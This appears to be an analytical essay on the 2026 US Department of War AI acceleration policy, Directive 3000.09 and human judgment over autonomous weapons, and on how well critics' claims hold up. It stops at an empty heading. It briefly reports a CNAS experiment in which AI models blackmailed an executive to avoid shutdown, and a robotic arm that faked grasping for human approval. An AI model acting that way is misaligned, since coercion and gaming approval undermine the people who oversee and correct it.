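# What arms control and humanitarian critics say about the US military's AI acceleration, and how well their claims are supported

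## The acceleration policy and its critics

In January 2026 the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, committed to quickly bringing artificial intelligence into every part of the armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the order in a six-page memorandum of 9 January, "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" (the January memo). President Donald Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Much of the policy concerns office software, data access and hiring, but it also covers software that helps officers choose targets and weapons that operate with little human direction. Those parts have drawn warnings from arms control organisations, former defense officials, the International Committee of the Red Cross and human rights campaigners.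 These critics agree with one another less than a quick reading of their statements suggests.

### The January memo

Most of the memo (Department of War, 2026) consists of orders with deadlines. Hegseth starts with seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single accountable leader who reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Each project also had six months to produce a first demonstration by real users.

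Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant aims to make deterrence more "dynamic", though it is hard to tell from that description what the project involves. The remaining two are for general use. GenAI.mil gives some three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Swarm Forge and Agent Network matter most to an argument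 about lethal force, but Hegseth gives each of them one sentence.

The standing rules that follow the projects may matter more than the projects do. Hegseth tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, to arrange with vendors for their newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael with power to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress did not write into law. His list of "blockers" includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network. Critics see the danger in waiving testing and certification rules. On the plain wording, the board could also waive a good deal of weapons policy, because much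 of that policy consists of the department's own directives.

The policy also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to write standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services, so that a vendor could no longer forbid a military use that the law permits. This demand led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The law firm Holland & Knight, advising contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expected the new criteria to favour vendors willing to support unrestricted lawful uses, and saw a conflict between those criteria and the safety rules that AI companies commonly attach to their products.

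Hegseth backs the policy with incentives. The digital office ranks AI efforts across the department by speed and impact, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The memo contains no matching measure of targeting errors or civilian harm, but an omission from a six-page strategy is weak evidence about the rules that apply elsewhere in the department.

### What NSPM-11 added

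Trump's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four "pillars". Two of these, adoption and adaptation, largely repeat the January programme for more agencies: fewer barriers, more suppliers and quick access to the best commercial models. Hegseth's text has less on the other two, assurance and accountability.

Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" here means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. Agencies must test and validate the systems and ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads remain answerable for how their people use AI, but the duties listed there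 concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans. The document mentions civilians in a war zone only once, in its opening statement of purpose.

Under the order, the secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and must review it every year. Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the new policy, though they can receive waivers of up to a year. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The order also replaces NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum on national security AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes that memorandum as a burden on adoption that left the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

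### The official case for speed

Hegseth argued for the policy at length on 12 January in a speech at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He said the Cold War system assumed that an invention would move in orderly steps from laboratory to weapon over decades. Private companies develop AI at a pace nobody can plan for, he argued, so a force that needs years to approve a model will always be fighting with an old one. He blamed the Pentagon for the delay, saying that after the Cold War the defense industry shrank to a handful of large contractors, the department kept adding committees, and equipment arrived years late at many times its proper cost.

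Meanwhile, he says, potential adversaries are running a wartime arms race. If that is right, caution also endangers soldiers, because they go into battle with worse tools. He therefore claims that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", a phrase whose meaning critics and supporters dispute. Michael made the same point in the Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

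Hegseth also argues that an organisation that never lets a project fail never finds out what works, so he wants many small trials with real units, feedback within days and quick corrections. On this view, speed is partly how the department gets to a reliable system. He does name a limit, defining responsible AI as truthful systems that the department employs securely and within the law.

Trump's order also argues that AI, used well, makes operations more precise and so spares civilians. It draws a moral contrast between the United States and competitors that, it says, use such systems with little regard for human oversight. It adds that troops who rely on a tool in combat need to know that its maker cannot switch it off.

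The pace of commercial AI is hard to dispute, but the claim about rivals is harder to check because neither Hegseth's memo nor Trump's order gives figures on what China or Russia has fielded. *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a University of Pennsylvania student research paper (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), lists Chinese work on drone swarms and an autonomous combat vehicle. It also cites a Brookings assessment that outsiders could not judge with high confidence how mature such systems were. That assessment dates from 2020, so it cannot settle the question for 2026.

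### The year in dates

- 9 January: Hegseth signs the January memo.
- 5 February: At a summit on responsible military AI, 35 of the 85 countries attending sign a joint declaration. The United States and China decline, as Grantland and colleagues note.
- 27 February: Hegseth directs officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department signs a deal with its competitor OpenAI, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The designation itself followed on 4 March, by the account in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).
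- 2 to 6 March: At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, more than 70 states support a binding standard of human control, a count that appears in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, from a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy.
- May: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.
- 5 June: Trump signs NSPM-11.
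- 10 June: The Senate Armed Services Committee finishes a draft defense bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft largely endorses such weapons while requiring human supervision and a means of stopping them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).
- 30 September: Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes.
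- 30 November: The officials building the command set their deadlines, with a nominee for commander due by 7 January 2027 and first operations by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, adds that they expect the secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law for it.

### Weapons, decision support and the law of war

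International humanitarian law governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that this law applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI. Three of its duties come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying a target.

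The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Such weapons have existed for decades. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship gun that, in automatic mode, detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire without a sailor picking out that missile. People make a more general decision beforehand by switching the mode on, and they can switch it off again. Few critics object to weapons like Phalanx. Their concern is with what autonomous weapons may attack, and where.

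A decision-support system processes data and proposes a target or a course of action, and a person formally decides. The current American example is the war on Iran. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). That figure covers all the targets struck, so it does not show how many an AI tool proposed or how closely an officer reviewed them before approving.

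The distinction matters because the dangers differ. The worry with autonomous weapons is that nobody judges the particular attack, and with decision support it is that the person who is supposed to judge it just accepts what the software proposes. The boundary is not always clear in practice, and a project like Agent Network, which runs from planning to execution, could be either, depending on how its builders design it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July, says that people routinely mix up semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems, and that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

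Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal policy that the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It assigns responsibility for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions, sets up a process for reviewing them, and requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### Four circles of critics

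Arms control organisations approach AI through the history of nuclear and conventional weapons, and they usually want limits that states accept together. The main one in Washington is the Arms Control Association, whose magazine *Arms Control Today* has followed the policy through the year, with Xiaodon Liang reporting on the Senate draft. Michael Klare, who has written on arms control for decades, discusses automated targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making together (Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*). This is typical of the group, which sees one government's procurement as something other governments will respond to. William Hartung, a long-standing critic of Pentagon spending, belongs here with some qualification. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung warn of an arms race, but they also suspect that the Pentagon uses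 AI to ask for more money, which one can believe without thinking the weapons especially dangerous.

Unlike the other critics, most of the former officials want the military to adopt AI and worry that it will do so badly. Michael Horowitz, a deputy assistant secretary of defense under Biden, was responsible for updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022 (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer. Both are now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, where they assessed Trump's June order (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change and calls the update of the weapons directive common sense. His concern is trust, because accountability rules work only if the people enforcing them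 respect checks on their own power. Nguyen reads the order as requiring both speed and safeguards, and asks Congress to write its main elements into law. When former officials like these object to a clause, their objection carries some extra weight because they share the policy's aim, though they also helped build the earlier system and may be inclined to think well of it.

The ICRC has a different standing from the other critics because states have given it a mandate to promote and guard humanitarian law, and it works with every side in a war. It generally addresses its warnings to all governments. It is worried about three military uses of AI, which are autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations. It argues that AI could speed up and widen warfare while making it less predictable, and that such systems are especially prone to fail when an enemy is trying to deceive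 them. In 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined the UN secretary-general in urging states to agree on new binding rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. But because the ICRC's warning about over-reliance on software is general, a writer who cites it against the Pentagon still has to show that American forces use such software in the way the ICRC fears.

Campaign groups openly seek a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and require human control over the rest. The best known are Human Rights Watch, where Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham have done much of the work on the subject, and Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found. They judge American policy by how far it is from such a treaty, so their reading of the January memo is the harshest of the four. In March, Human Rights Watch wrote that the memo had "apparently removed" the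 requirement of human judgment. The group also does field research. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva in June, cites the group's documentation of Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza. That is first-hand research on how such tools endanger civilians, though it concerns Israel's military rather than the US military.

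## Telling evidence from inference in a critic's claim

Human Rights Watch's research in Gaza applies to American forces only to the extent that their tools and rules resemble Israel's, and showing that resemblance takes further evidence. Most warnings about the Pentagon's AI policy have a similar gap between evidence and conclusion. Readers can find it more easily by asking whether a warning rests on the words of an order, a record of what US forces did, experience from elsewhere, or just the way officials talk.

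### Four kinds of support

Some claims are *stated in a document*, meaning that an order, law, budget or contract contains them. Anyone can check such a claim, but the document shows only what its signer required, not whether anyone complied. For example, Hegseth's rule says new commercial models must reach the forces within 30 days of release. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that security approval for a model routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. So a critic cannot cite the rule as proof that month-old models are already in use.

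*Documented practice* is a recorded event, figure, test result or sworn statement about what the US military did. It is the strongest support for a claim about current conduct, but it usually covers few cases and seldom shows what caused them. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its guidance on responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so ten projects cannot represent them all, and some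 of the ten were at an early stage. The answers also do not show that Hegseth's push for speed caused the shortfall, since the guidance dates from 2021 and teams could have neglected it for years.

Other support is *carried over from other cases*, meaning other systems, other armed forces or laboratory studies. It can show that a failure is possible and often how it happens. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which leading AI models, placed in a simulated company, regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS concedes that critics reasonably call such scenarios unrealistic, and that models have so far misbehaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. Even an American military case can be of this kind. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado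 and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Those accidents are a good argument for testing, but Patriot ran on conventional software whose rules engineers could trace, so they are weaker evidence about neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading the code.

Last, a claim may be *inferred from rhetoric*, based only on tone, slogans or what an official text leaves out. Rhetoric can be good evidence of what a leader values, but on its own it cannot show that a rule has changed or a system has failed.

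One warning often rests on several of these. A critic who warns that the Pentagon will field AI that does not do what commanders intend might cite the 30-day rule (a document), the three officials who did not know about monitoring (practice), the blackmail experiment (another case) and Hegseth's talk of speed (rhetoric). An official who shows that the experiment was artificial has answered only one of these four points.

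### When tone is evidence

Some inferences from rhetoric are reasonable. People in a large organisation decide many things that no rule covers, such as how long to keep testing or whether to put a doubt in writing, partly by guessing what their superiors will reward. In his Starbase speech, Hegseth said, "You want to block? You can work somewhere else," according to the transcript that the Department of War published. He added that the deputy secretary could reassign or dismiss the staff of an office that persisted in withholding data. After that, an engineer with reservations about a model might well keep them quiet.

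In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that competition with other states pressures US forces to adopt AI quickly, which can leave an institution with less patience for deep evaluation and debate. Both work at the National Defense University but write in a personal capacity. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no case in which this happened. There is also some evidence against a strong effect. Three months after the memo, Courtney found that leaders were demanding wartime speed but the purchasing workforce still kept a peacetime pace.

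The inference can be tested. Records from the Barrier Removal Board would support it if they showed members waiving a requirement over the objections of the people responsible for it. A run of reassignments among officials who had delayed a system would also support it, as would projects cutting their evaluations after January for no technical reason. A pace-setting project would be evidence against it if the project missed its deadline because evaluators found a fault and its leader kept the job.

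The closest thing to such evidence so far concerns staffing. The division that promotes responsible AI across the department has been authorized to fill ten positions since 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three. GAO's auditors wrote that it was unlikely to fill the rest. That fits what the critics would predict. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, officials attributed this to a restructuring after the digital office moved under Emil Michael. That move took place in August 2025, five months before the memo.

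### What "imperfect alignment" means

In a January memo, Hegseth told the military to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Critics quote this more than almost anything else in the memo because it reads like an admission, but what he was admitting depends on the meaning of "alignment".

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the objectives people intended for it. CNAS gives the example of a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using the approval of people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A misaligned system can therefore pass its tests, and making it more capable may make things worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things gets better at finding them. If Hegseth meant alignment in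 this sense, he accepted that troops would use models with faults of this kind. CNAS interprets him this way but also calls the policy's urgency appropriate, so a critic who cites the paper for the danger should mention that it does not reject the trade-off.

In office language, alignment means that everyone with a stake in a decision has agreed to it. The Starbase speech favours this reading. Just before the same line, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", and in the military "staffing" a proposal means sending it round the offices for comment and approval. The wording of the memo, as the Department of War issued it, also favours this reading. Hegseth uses forms of the word twice more in it, calling his order "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan and telling officials to make sure that existing guidance "aligns with" the memo. Neither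 use concerns how a model behaves. When he does discuss that, in a passage about ideology, he writes of "tuning".

Others read the sentence more loosely, as a statement about attitude. Courtney lists it under the memo's effect on culture, next to the threat to review funding for exercises that make no real use of AI. Abou-Elias and Hartung treat it as part of an instruction to put speed of deployment above everything else.

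The sentence appears in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", in which Hegseth gives one order. The digital office must measure how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy their systems and how long their operational cycles take, and make those figures a focus of the monthly reports. He does not tell anyone to accept a particular error rate or to field a model with a known fault. Abou-Elias and Hartung then assert that success now means the rate of adoption rather than reliability or performance. That is a fair description of this paragraph but too strong for the whole memo, because Hegseth later orders measures of "mission impact" as well as usage and says that these will largely decide future funding. He does not define mission impact, though, and usage is itself a measure of adoption.

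Hegseth seems more likely to have meant agreement among offices, but that reading is still worrying because the offices he no longer wants to wait for can include lawyers and testers, the people most likely to catch a misaligned model. He may have meant both senses, since by his own account his new AI team came largely from companies such as Palantir, Databricks and Meta, where the technical sense is familiar. Agencies' written duty has since changed, because in June the White House ordered them to ensure that their AI is steerable and controllable, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. A critic can cite a document to show that Hegseth ranked delay as the greater risk, but the claim that he knowingly accepted AI with the wrong objectives remains an inference from an ambiguous word. Guidance on how the digital office defines its speed measures, or a project that went ahead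 despite a known fault, would be better evidence than his wording.

### The missing ethics principles

The other example concerns an omission from Hegseth's memo. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported in January that the memo does not mention the ethical use of AI. This is correct for the six public pages, but the inference that "ethics are out" is harder to justify. Human Rights Watch makes a similar inference when it writes that Hegseth apparently removed the requirement of human judgment, but Defense One acknowledges in its article that he did not explicitly rescind the older preference for human control.

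The department formally adopted the five principles in February 2020 (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo reaffirmed the principles and added six "tenets" for applying them, and a 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 tasks. None of this was ever very strict. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a department instruction.

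An omission is evidence only if the writer would probably have mentioned the thing if he still cared about it. Hegseth devotes a passage to responsible AI, so there is some reason to expect a mention here. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he rejects models with ideological tuning and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He also gives the digital office 90 days to set benchmarks for "objectivity". Mark Dalton, in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, objects that this mixes a real technical need with politics, and asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. That is a good question, but nothing in the passage withdraws the demand that systems be reliable or traceable.

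Hegseth went further in the speech, saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." "Equitable" is one of the five principles, under which the department promised to minimise unintended bias. He also said that accuracy, relevance to the mission and freedom from ideological limits on lawful use would "alone" be the standard for judging models. These statements are stronger evidence for the critics than the omission, but he attacked only one principle by name and did not mention the other four.

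This administration tends to be open about what it abolishes, which counts against the idea of a silent repeal. In the same speech, Hegseth dissolved three innovation councils by name. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that Trump's June order rescinded the Biden memorandum it replaced. The principles came from a defense secretary's memo, so Hegseth could have ended them in a sentence. Instead, he told the digital office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his own memo and, unlike with his other orders in that passage, set no deadline. The principles therefore stayed in force, but officials gained permission to rewrite them.

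There is little sign that the department has dropped its AI ethical principles. In September 2025, before the memo, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) promised on its *Responsible AI* web page that the department would not develop or deploy AI that was inconsistent with the principles. In July 2026 the CDAO site still had a question for project teams about how they ensured that their systems met them. Tradewinds, a site that helps the department buy AI, offered a toolkit in February for checking projects against the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so someone had apparently updated the department's name and kept the principles. Web pages can stay up after a policy ends, but in October GAO also treated the principles and the 2022 plan as current. CDAO officials told the auditors that their policy branch "plans to" write new AI policy or adjust what exists.

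The new guidance issued so far follows the passage on ideology. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the department's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates for enforcing Trump's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. The subject is partisan, but one of the rules requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which a person worried about targeting would also want.

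Congress also requires the secretary to set up a team to assess AI models, under the defense authorisation act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, three weeks before the memo. Courtney explains that the team must develop a department-wide assessment framework that includes "principles for the ethical use of AI". Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement because it is in a statute.

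So "abandoned" is wrong as a description of the rules. It better describes the effort behind them, but the evidence for that is documented practice, not the omission. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the audit, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, four years after the department drew it up. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That gap began in the last months of the Biden administration and ended before Hegseth signed his memo, so some of the neglect has nothing to do with him. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

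### Secrecy on both sides

All of this concerns the public text, but Hegseth also refers to a classified annex, and to other classified annexes, whose "special initiatives" he wants officials to accelerate along with the rest. Critics cannot know whether those pages loosen limits on weapons, tighten them or do not address them. An official who knows of a safeguard there cannot quote it in reply. Because the six public pages are not the whole policy, any argument based on what they omit is weaker. Officials are not entitled to the benefit of the doubt either, since an assurance that the classified pages answer a criticism is no easier to check than a suspicion that they contain the worst part of the policy.

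Secrecy can also hamper people inside the military. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that tools for responsible AI were not available in its classified environment, and that the Air Force told GAO it could not see enough of the data or algorithms in companies' proprietary models.

The Pentagon also withholds some information that isn't classified. In November, after Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the digital office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new site names two leaders but omits details it used to publish about the office's structure and priorities. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for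 command and intelligence. Officials could answer that question, so their refusal gives some documented support to complaints about accountability, but it is not evidence about how well Maven works.

Auditors and congressional committees with access to classified material can check some of these claims, but only slowly. GAO started its review in September 2024 and published it in October 2026, while Hegseth's projects had six months to reach a first demonstration.

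## Whether the requirement of human judgment has been removed

The public text of Hegseth's January memo does not remove the requirement that people exercise judgment over the use of force. That requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which the White House and the Pentagon both still treated as current policy in June. But the requirement has always allowed more than many critics and some officials believe, and the department has been under orders since June to update the directive.

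### Judgment, control and the loop

The Department of Defense directive sets "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a standard for the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its glossary defines more than a dozen terms, including "operating state", but does not define human judgment or what makes a level of it appropriate.

American officials left the phrase vague on purpose. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right amount of judgment depends on where the weapon operates, what it is for, how much time there is to act and how it might fail. A captain on the open sea might exercise enough judgment by switching on a missile defence gun, but a single decision like that could be far too little for a drone hunting vehicles in a town.

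The judgment does not have to concern each target. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring people to help decide "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. In her example, quoted in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. So an officer can satisfy the standard before launch, without having seen what the weapon later hits.

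Many governments and campaign groups want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", which is a stricter standard. It has no settled definition either, but its supporters generally want people to keep control over individual attacks as well as over the decision to send the weapon. In January, Defense One mistakenly attributed this standard to US policy. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and readers who accept the attribution will think Hegseth gave up a promise that the Pentagon never made.

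With a human "in the loop", a weapon cannot fire until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can fire by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. Neither phrase is in the directive. An operator who approves every target in a second without looking is in the loop but exercises hardly any judgment, while a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea may exercise a good deal of judgment without approving any particular target.

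### What the directive allows

Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that US policy forbids autonomous weapons, or at least requires a person to approve each strike. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the military's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says he is "simply wrong".

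A defense official was still making this mistake in June 2026, telling NOTUS that, according to the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contradicts this. It defines an autonomous weapon in terms close to the ICRC's, as one that needs no operator after activation, and much of the rest of the document explains how officials may approve such a weapon.

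Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters at its release that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. Inside Defense reported that he called it "not a major policy change". The document grew from 15 pages to 24, but the additions were mainly ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that they found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

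Officials classify a weapon by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. A general type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself. If an operator can end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous.

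The same weapon can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on whether an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a family of Anduril drones that can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes that decision, so in practice the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon. An American commander could not remove this step on his own authority, because the directive requires specific approval from senior officials to use a weapon outside the exempt categories.

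According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapons. Just Security knows of no report to the contrary, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. But the directive does not prohibit such weapons, and it leaves the decision to the officials who approve weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy or to which systems.

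The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon. Software that proposes targets to a planner therefore seems to fall outside it, unless it is part of a weapon. Even if its text stays the same, the directive does little to address the concerns of critics who worry mainly about decision support, as in the Iran war.

### How the senior review works

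For most autonomous weapons, senior officials must check that the design leaves room for human judgment, and they must do it twice.

1. *Sorting.* The service or agency behind a weapon works out whether it needs the review and should document any decision that it does not. Four kinds are exempt. These are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, supervised weapons that defend drones, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that attack objects, so any autonomous weapon meant to attack people needs the review.
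2. *Before formal development.* The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must be able to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. There must also be a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
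3. *Testing.* Engineers and evaluators try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures. They also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
4. *Before fielding.* The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place, and the other two officials look again. This time they want demonstrations instead of plans. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off, and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers complete their review.
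5. *After fielding.* The service monitors the weapon. If someone changes its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings so much that it no longer matches what the officials approved, it has to go through both reviews again.

The review starts fairly late. Outside the largest programmes, "formal development" begins only after engineers have matured the technology and passed a preliminary design review. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The elite units in Swarm Forge could therefore probably experiment with an autonomous weapon before any of these officials approved it.

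Emil Michael, one of three officials who must all approve a weapon's development, also heads the Barrier Removal Board. He is therefore responsible for both reviewing weapons and speeding them along. Either of the other two officials can still refuse approval.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The text does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver can set aside the approvals and the list of what the officials must verify, but the separate paragraphs on human judgment and testing stay in force. A weapon that skips the review must therefore still let people exercise appropriate judgment, but no senior official has to confirm that it does before troops use it.

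Congress has made such waivers harder to hide. Basumallik and colleagues explain that section 1061 of the defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gives the department 30 days to tell the defense committees in writing about any waiver of the directive. The department must give its reasons, describe the weapon and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

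### The claim that the memo removed it

Human Rights Watch wrote in March that the January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement, but it quoted no clause of the memo. The claim appears to be an inference from the memo's rhetoric, since the only argument given is that the memo puts accelerated adoption first to achieve "Military AI Dominance", which "would contravene those standards". The department could speed up adoption and still keep the requirement, and the public text of Hegseth's memo mentions neither the directive nor human judgment.

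The group could have used better grounds, such as the "any lawful use" clause, which suggests that the law is the only limit Hegseth recognises. The Arms Control Association more carefully interprets his order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. However, the clause binds vendors and does not release the department from its own policies, which can require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon even if it is lawful.

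The claim could also rest on the instruction to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo. An official could cite that instruction as a reason to rewrite the directive, but the instruction itself did not rewrite anything, at least outside the classified annexes.

The best support for the claim that the requirement has been removed is the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive the department's own rules, which seems to extend to the directive. The board may let officials bypass the senior review without an urgent military need or the deputy secretary's agreement. It may also let them bypass the human judgment standard itself, which the directive's own waiver does not cover. This is a serious weakness, though no public record shows the board using its power this way. Congress's notification rule would also seem to apply, because it covers waivers of the directive regardless of who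 grants them.

Later events count against the claim. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would be odd if its central requirement had been removed five months earlier. That month a defense official cited the directive to NOTUS as established policy, though the official misdescribed it. If Hegseth had removed the requirement in January, the department would have had to brief Congress on the change by February, but none of the senators who wrote about the subject in June gave any sign of having been briefed.

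Human Rights Watch could not have known most of this in March, and it did write "apparently", but the evidence now contradicts critics who repeat the sentence. They could accurately say that Hegseth gave officials a way to set the requirement aside without repealing it, and that the public cannot tell whether they have.

### The rewrite ordered in June

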